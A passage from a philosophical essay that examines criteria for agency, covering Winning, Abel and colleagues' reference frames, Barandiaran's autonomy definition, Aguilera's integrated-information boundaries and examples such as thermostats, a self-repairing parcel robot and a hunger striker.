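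On Winning's account, agency requires still more. An agent chooses one state of affairs over another out of preference, so it must be able to represent a state of affairs separately from what to do about it. It must also recognise that the same thing may be under its control at one time and outside it at another. The toy thermostat's "cold" state has no content apart from its effect on the heater, and the thermostat cannot detect that a reversed heater has put the room's temperature beyond its control. Winning's example is a toaster, which makes toast for no reason of its own, though its user may have one. A bacterium would probably fail these requirements too, so the account gives it no obvious advantage over an equally good controller.

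The weak point is the claim that a device's categories are its own. The thermostat responds the same way at 5 degrees and at 19 only if we ignore tiny differences in how the switch moves. At the finest level of detail, no two events inside it are alike, so there are no categories. Winning accepts that categories appear only when a description leaves out detail, but argues that the device's organisation determines which details to leave out. A critic can answer that an outside observer has to choose a level of description before seeing this organisation.

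### Does each condition depend on a reference frame?

Abel and colleagues generalize this criticism. They divide the 2009 account into four conditions, by separating having a goal from adapting in pursuit of it, and argue that applying each condition requires first making a choice that the system itself does not settle. Together, the four choices form a *reference frame*, so a system is an agent only relative to a frame.

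The first choice is where to draw the boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of what acts and observes or just an object in the hand. Likewise, one could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers. This choice can change which policy counts as best for the program.

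The second choice is which variables to use in deciding whether a system is the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its flapping, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues rely on the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, under which a thermometer can lose the label "decision" when a blueprint is added to the model.

Goals are a difficult criterion because every system with outputs has some goal that fits its behaviour. A broken thermostat that always gives a setting of 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of giving that setting, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have long known that a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. They deal with this by adding a principle, such as a preference for simpler rewards. The principle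 can exclude silly goals, but Abel and colleagues count it as part of the frame.

The last choice is which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The toy thermostat adapts if switching its heater counts, but not if only a change in its table does. Abel and co-authors had already proved in 2023 that every policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes one treats as meaningful.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that a verdict on agency is incomplete without these choices. Their further claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing. For boundaries, variables and adaptation, their examples show that at least two choices are sometimes plausible, but one may still be better than another. In physics, a passenger's speed also depends on a reference frame, but an exact rule converts her speed relative to the train into her speed relative to the track. Abel and colleagues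 have no such rule for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive power, in the spirit of Dennett, as one possible principle. That principle would count against attributing a goal to the broken thermostat, because doing so adds no predictions to those we can make from "it is stuck at 20".

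### Replies from the biological side

A frame need not belong to anyone. A train's speed relative to the track, for example, is a fact whether or not anybody measures it. This weakens a reply that defenders of biological autonomy could make by repeating the argument about an endless series of observers. They could say that if agency exists only relative to a frame, and an agent has to choose the frame, then nothing explains the first agent.

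A stronger reply is that the 2009 definition lets us find the boundary by asking which processes would run down without the others. Abel and colleagues do not discuss this test. A stick lasts as well in a cupboard as in a person's hand, so by this test it is not part of her, even when she is using it to feel her way. Barandiaran and colleagues are less sure about this than their definition suggests, since they list the status of tools among their unsolved problems.

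The reply also needs to specify how soon a part must decay to count as dependent, because a membrane soon falls apart without the rest of the cell, while a thermostat's metal strip may take centuries to corrode. *A Matter of Time* makes timescale an explicit part of the theory. It holds that the parts that constrain an organism's processes act, decay and regenerate on different characteristic timescales, and it grades systems by four separate conditions: regenerating those parts, acting in ways that favour staying alive, adjusting to the environment in anticipation, and rebuilding the standards that define the organism's future survival. The grades still depend on a scale, which Abel and colleagues could call part of a frame, but they would find it harder to call the scale arbitrary because it comes from measured rates of decay and repair.

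Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (2018), tried to calculate where an individual's boundary lies. They object that the 2009 definition fixes the individual first and then asks how it interacts, although in living things the individual seems to form and interact at the same time. Their model has three units in a loop: a sensor, a motor and an environment. An extra connection lets the motor affect the sensor directly. They used Φ ("phi"), a quantity from integrated information theory, to measure how far a group of units forms a single whole. Φ is above zero when cutting the group in two would lose information about its past and future states. They drew the boundary around the group with the highest Φ.

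When the extra connection was strong, the sensor and motor formed the most integrated group, practically blind to the environment. When it was weak, the most integrated group was all three units together. At a strength of about 1.1, the boundary moved back and forth as the system ran, and Aguilera and colleagues suggest that agency lies in this movement. If ΔΦ is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of the whole, their measure is

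A = (average size of ΔΦ) − (size of average ΔΦ).

If ΔΦ is always 0.2, A is zero. If ΔΦ alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, its average is zero and A is 0.2. In a second model, Aguilera and colleagues used simulated evolution to produce controllers that follow a moving light. They report that when the task was hard, the successful controllers were close to a similar transition.

The calculation derives a boundary from causes and effects, not from what an observer finds useful. But Aguilera and colleagues first had to decide that the system consists of three units changing in discrete steps, so the observer still has a choice, though a narrower one.

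Ohmura and colleagues reject observer-based approaches for a different reason. They think the three conditions proposed in 2009 need an explanation of how a system starts an action, and that Dennett's intentional stance cannot provide one because it describes how a system looks to an observer. Their objection is a reason to want an account that does not depend on a frame, but it does not prove that one exists.

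### A robot that looks after itself for somebody else

Suppose an owner built a robot to deliver parcels, and it could recharge itself, replace its worn parts and make the replacements from scrap. If every part depended on the others in this way, the robot would arguably meet the first half of the 2009 definition without being alive. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk stresses that the three conditions do not mention being alive, and uses them to argue that groups of people, and people together with their machines, can be agents.

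Under the second half of the definition, a system is an agent only with respect to a particular interaction, so the robot can be an agent in one task and not in another. It is an agent when it looks for a charging point, since charging keeps it going, but not when it delivers a parcel, if delivering does nothing for the robot. If the owner supplies electricity only in return for deliveries, however, delivering parcels helps to maintain the robot, and it becomes an agent in its deliveries too, although its movements on the road are exactly the same. People are in a similar position when they work for employers who set their tasks. Barandiaran and colleagues allow a norm to come partly from society, provided that the individual adopts it and succeeds or fails by it.

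*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls an agent autonomous only if nobody keeps authority over it. It gives no weight to whether the agent maintains itself or where its goals came from. An agent that another agent built and released is autonomous from its first step, even if its maker chose all its goals. The parcel robot is not autonomous while its owner can redirect it, however well it repairs itself. If the owner gave up that authority, the robot would become autonomous without any change inside it, provided it met the other conditions for being an agent.

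The two accounts use "autonomous" to mean different things. The first concerns what the robot needs in order to exist, and the second concerns who may tell it what to do. A court would care more about the second, but a biologist asking why the robot moves towards a charging point when its battery is low would learn more from the first.

### Acting against survival

Some organisms act in ways that kill them. A honeybee may die after stinging an intruder, and a person on hunger strike refuses food for a political cause. If agents had to act for their own survival, the hunger striker would stop being an agent just when she seems to be acting most deliberately.

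The bee's sting helps to maintain the agent if the agent is the colony rather than the bee. Babcock and McShea suggest that where an insect colony works much like an organism, the colony may be the agent for many behaviours, and a single insect mainly a part of it. Treating the group as the agent works badly for the hunger striker, who may be acting alone and against the wishes of everybody around her.

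Barandiaran and colleagues give a broader answer, that the processes an agent maintains need not be biological. They may be habits, patterns of brain activity or social practices, each of which can keep itself going and so have its own norms. A person who damages her health by smoking is still maintaining a habit, and the hunger striker maintains her commitments and her sense of who she is. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still treats agency as a kind of organised autonomy that extends from the first cells to human beings.

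This answer allows the hunger striker to count as an agent, but it may also allow some simple machines to count. Suppose an automatic greenhouse window opens when the air inside is hot and closes when it is cold. Opening the window cools the air, which makes the window close. Closing it lets the sun warm the air, which makes the window open again. Each process depends on the one before and brings about the next, and if somebody jams the window, the cycle stops. The window also keeps the cycle going by changing how the greenhouse exchanges heat with the outside air. If a habit can be an agent's organisation, this cycle seems to fit the wording of the definition too.

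A habit weakens when a person stops practising it, so somebody who takes it up again years later has to rebuild part of it. If the greenhouse's window jams, the cycle restarts at full strength once somebody frees the window. This difference is a better reason to say that nothing is at stake for the greenhouse than the fact that its window, hinges and glass would remain if the cycle stopped, since a smoker's hands, lungs and brain also remain after she gives up.
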